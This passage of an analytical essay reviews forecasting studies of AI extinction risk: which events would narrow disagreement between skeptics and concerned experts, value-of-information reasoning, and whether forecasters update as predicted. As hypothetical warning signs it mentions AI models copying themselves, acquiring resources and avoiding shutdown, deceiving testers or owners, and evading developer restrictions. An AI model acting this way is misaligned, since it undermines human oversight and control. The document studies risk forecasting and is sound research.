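### The event that would bring the two sides closest

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 candidate events. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four questions. They estimated the chance that each event would happen and the risk if it did. FRI calculated the risk if it didn't.

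In the event that stood out, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, 49 would converge more on this event than on any other with a 2030 deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median effect, whom they call Blake and Yael.

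| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR reports these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of such a report | 15% | 31.5% | – |

To find the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two chances of a report into a single chance of about 22%. They say the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points, or by 5.35%. That percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

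Even that small reduction exists only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the report is. If the report has the 31.5% probability Yael gives it, her estimate should on average stay at 22.9%, so the gap wouldn't shrink. If it has the 15% probability Blake gives it, the gap would shrink by 1.8 points on average. Two coherent people who agree on an event's probability can never expect it to reduce the gap between them in percentage points. Anyone looking for events that would settle arguments therefore needs ones that one side expects and the other doesn't.

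Most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that METR won't report these abilities by 2030, in which case the concerned group would lower their estimates a little. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR did report them, but saw only a 1% chance of such a report.

Some concerned participants took a report as a sign that dangerous AI was closer, while others were reassured that testers had caught the problem in time. People disagreed even more about a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower risk, and four no change. These answers were mostly evidential, in the sense used for the biorisk safeguards, so we can infer little from them about whether growth itself is dangerous.

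Of the events with a 2030 deadline, both groups would learn most from a change of mind among people they trusted. That event was the XPT's superforecasters raising their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5% for the skeptics, and three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates for the concerned. The researchers' change would not affect the median skeptic's estimate. It makes sense to treat such changes of mind as evidence that something important has happened, but they are awkward warning signs for a government because they don't show what happened.

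Events before 2030 may also come too early to change these estimates much. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or making people miserable, the median estimates were 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned. The skeptics expected most of that danger after 2100. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and a skeptic who expects trouble in the 2200s would learn little from its absence in the 2020s.

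### Questions built from interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews instead of debates. They spoke for about an hour each with three superforecasters and 21 experts, 13 of whom put extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen, usually by 2030, and would change that probability a lot. Assuming this event had happened, the interviewee named a second one with a later date, and then often a third. The result is a branching diagram called a conditional tree. Its events are warning signs rather than necessary steps like Carlsmith's premises.

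A separate team turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. For example, one expert wanted to know whether AI would exclude large numbers of people from some important part of life. The finished question lists five ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or denying at least 1% of a country's people access to their money for a year.

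Eight superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They then spent about 20 minutes per forecast on 13 of those questions and on ten popular AI questions from the public forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular one. The best was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world will then fail to respond effectively. It scored 6.34%, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, interview questions scored nine times as high on average as popular ones (p = .025).

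The comparison favors the interviews in two ways. The interviewers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions, while people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them. The researchers also picked most of the 13 interview questions because they seemed promising, based partly on quick ratings by the same superforecasters, but picked the ten website questions mainly because they were popular.

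Two of the 13 came at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings, as a check. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, much like the popular questions, which averaged about 0.12%. So the interviews alone didn't guarantee a good question, and the selection afterwards probably mattered a great deal. A forecasting website could score its existing questions the same way without interviewing anyone. (The quick ratings were far from perfect, though. They had initially eliminated the question that later came first.)

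With eight people, one answer can also dominate an average. The question about AI locking people out came second with an average score of 3.55%, mostly because one superforecaster's score was 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%.

McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, each of whom answered only some of the questions. The most informative question for them was whether, in 2070, the world will still lack an AGI that passes tests of both ability and alignment. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. As in the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group cared most about alignment and the skeptics more about visible harm, but the samples are too small to show that any one question is more informative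 than another.

### When an answer changes a decision

In decision theory, the value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve if we learn some fact before making it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a government can prevent it with a precaution costing 10. The precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%.

At Selma's 5%, the government does nothing and expects to lose 5 units. If it can first learn whether C happens, it has a 20% chance of facing a 15% risk, in which case it pays 10 for the precaution. Otherwise it faces a 2.5% risk and accepts an expected loss of 2.5. Its total expected loss is:

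0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4

Learning about C is therefore worth 1 unit, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much, for instance by funding tests that would detect C.

Now compare two other events, D and E, that are also coherent with a risk of 5%.

| Event | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | FRI's score | Value for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 1 |
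| D | 20% | 9% | 4% | 1.8% | 0 |
| E | 1% | 30% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.2 |

D would nearly double Selma's estimate, but the government would not take the precaution whether or not D happened, so learning about D has no value to it. E scores slightly lower than D, but learning about E has some value because it would lead the government to take the precaution. If the precaution were cheaper and worth taking above 8%, learning about D would have value too. Judging which events are worth learning about therefore requires knowing the threshold as well as how much each event would change beliefs.

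The concerned participants would want this precaution and the skeptics wouldn't, and very little on the adversarial collaboration's list of events that might happen by 2030 would change either choice. None of the events would raise the median skeptic's estimate even to 2%. The median concerned participant starts at 25% and would drop below 10% only after one of four events, such as a widely accepted solution to the alignment problem in theory or an enforced six-month pause in AI research.

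A precaution with small enough downsides would be worth taking for both sides. One skeptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. If that is right, the two sides can agree on what to do even if their risk estimates stay as far apart as they are now.

Events that don't change a decision separately may change it together. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees project estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of four events. Their average started at 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% if AI accidentally killed a million people and experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible. If AI also locked people out of part of life and developers had to shut down a power-seeking system, the average reached about 10%, the government's threshold.

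Timing also matters, because the calculation for C assumes that the precaution still works once the government has its answer. The superforecasters' top-scoring event, an accident with a million deaths, would be a very clear warning, but most governments would want to act before it happened.

### Do people update as they said they would?

All these figures depend on people being able to predict their own reactions. The biorisk panels give some reason to doubt that they can, since the later panel showed no sign of the jump that the first had predicted.

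Rosenberg and colleagues found similar signs within their own project. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates within two months because policymakers had begun to pay attention. These responses could be consistent, since a single law is weaker evidence than a change in the political mood. In that case, the list of events had left out the change that led participants to lower their estimates.

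Thinking for longer could change whether an event raised or lowered people's risk estimates. Concerned participants considered a pair of disasters in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. When they spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started with. Some may have decided that such disasters would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median may not mean much.

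Two of the seven superforecasters in the conditional-trees project also raised their unconditional estimates about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, without being told that any of the events had happened. One went from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the group had predicted a smaller change for every event with a 2030 deadline except AI locking people out. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news in the intervening months or thinking through scenarios may have caused the increases.

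Both projects used small groups chosen for their strong views. The concerned participants started with a median estimate of 25%, far above the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction in the XPT, so the events that would change these participants' estimates might not change a typical expert's.

A broadly worded question can also resolve "yes" because of a much milder event than people had imagined. One question from the interviews, about deceptive AI, resolves "yes" if a leading lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. The report could describe an AI that hid a theft from its owners or one that misled testers in an artificial exercise. The superforecasters expected a "yes" to roughly triple their estimates on average, but the second case might reasonably change them very little.

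Other criteria become outdated as AI improves. The question about aligned AGI measures ability partly by requiring an average score of 90% on a set of exam questions, on which GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. Today's models do well on exams of that kind, and few people would now consider a high score a sign of AGI. The question about power-seeking covers any system that cost at least $5 million to develop, which is a low bar for a leading model. The answer is "yes" if such a system merely tries to get around its developers' restrictions and they then disable it.

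Most of the high-scoring events have until 2030 or later to happen. If an event happens early, researchers can test right away whether people update their risk estimates as they predicted. In the more common case, where the event doesn't happen, they have to wait for the deadline. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying the participants again as the questions resolve.

It would be better to ask them every year. Suppose Selma's estimate drifts from 5% to 12% by 2029 for unrelated reasons, and then C happens and she says 15%, as she had predicted. Comparing only her first and last answers would suggest that C raised her estimate by ten points, when it raised it by three.
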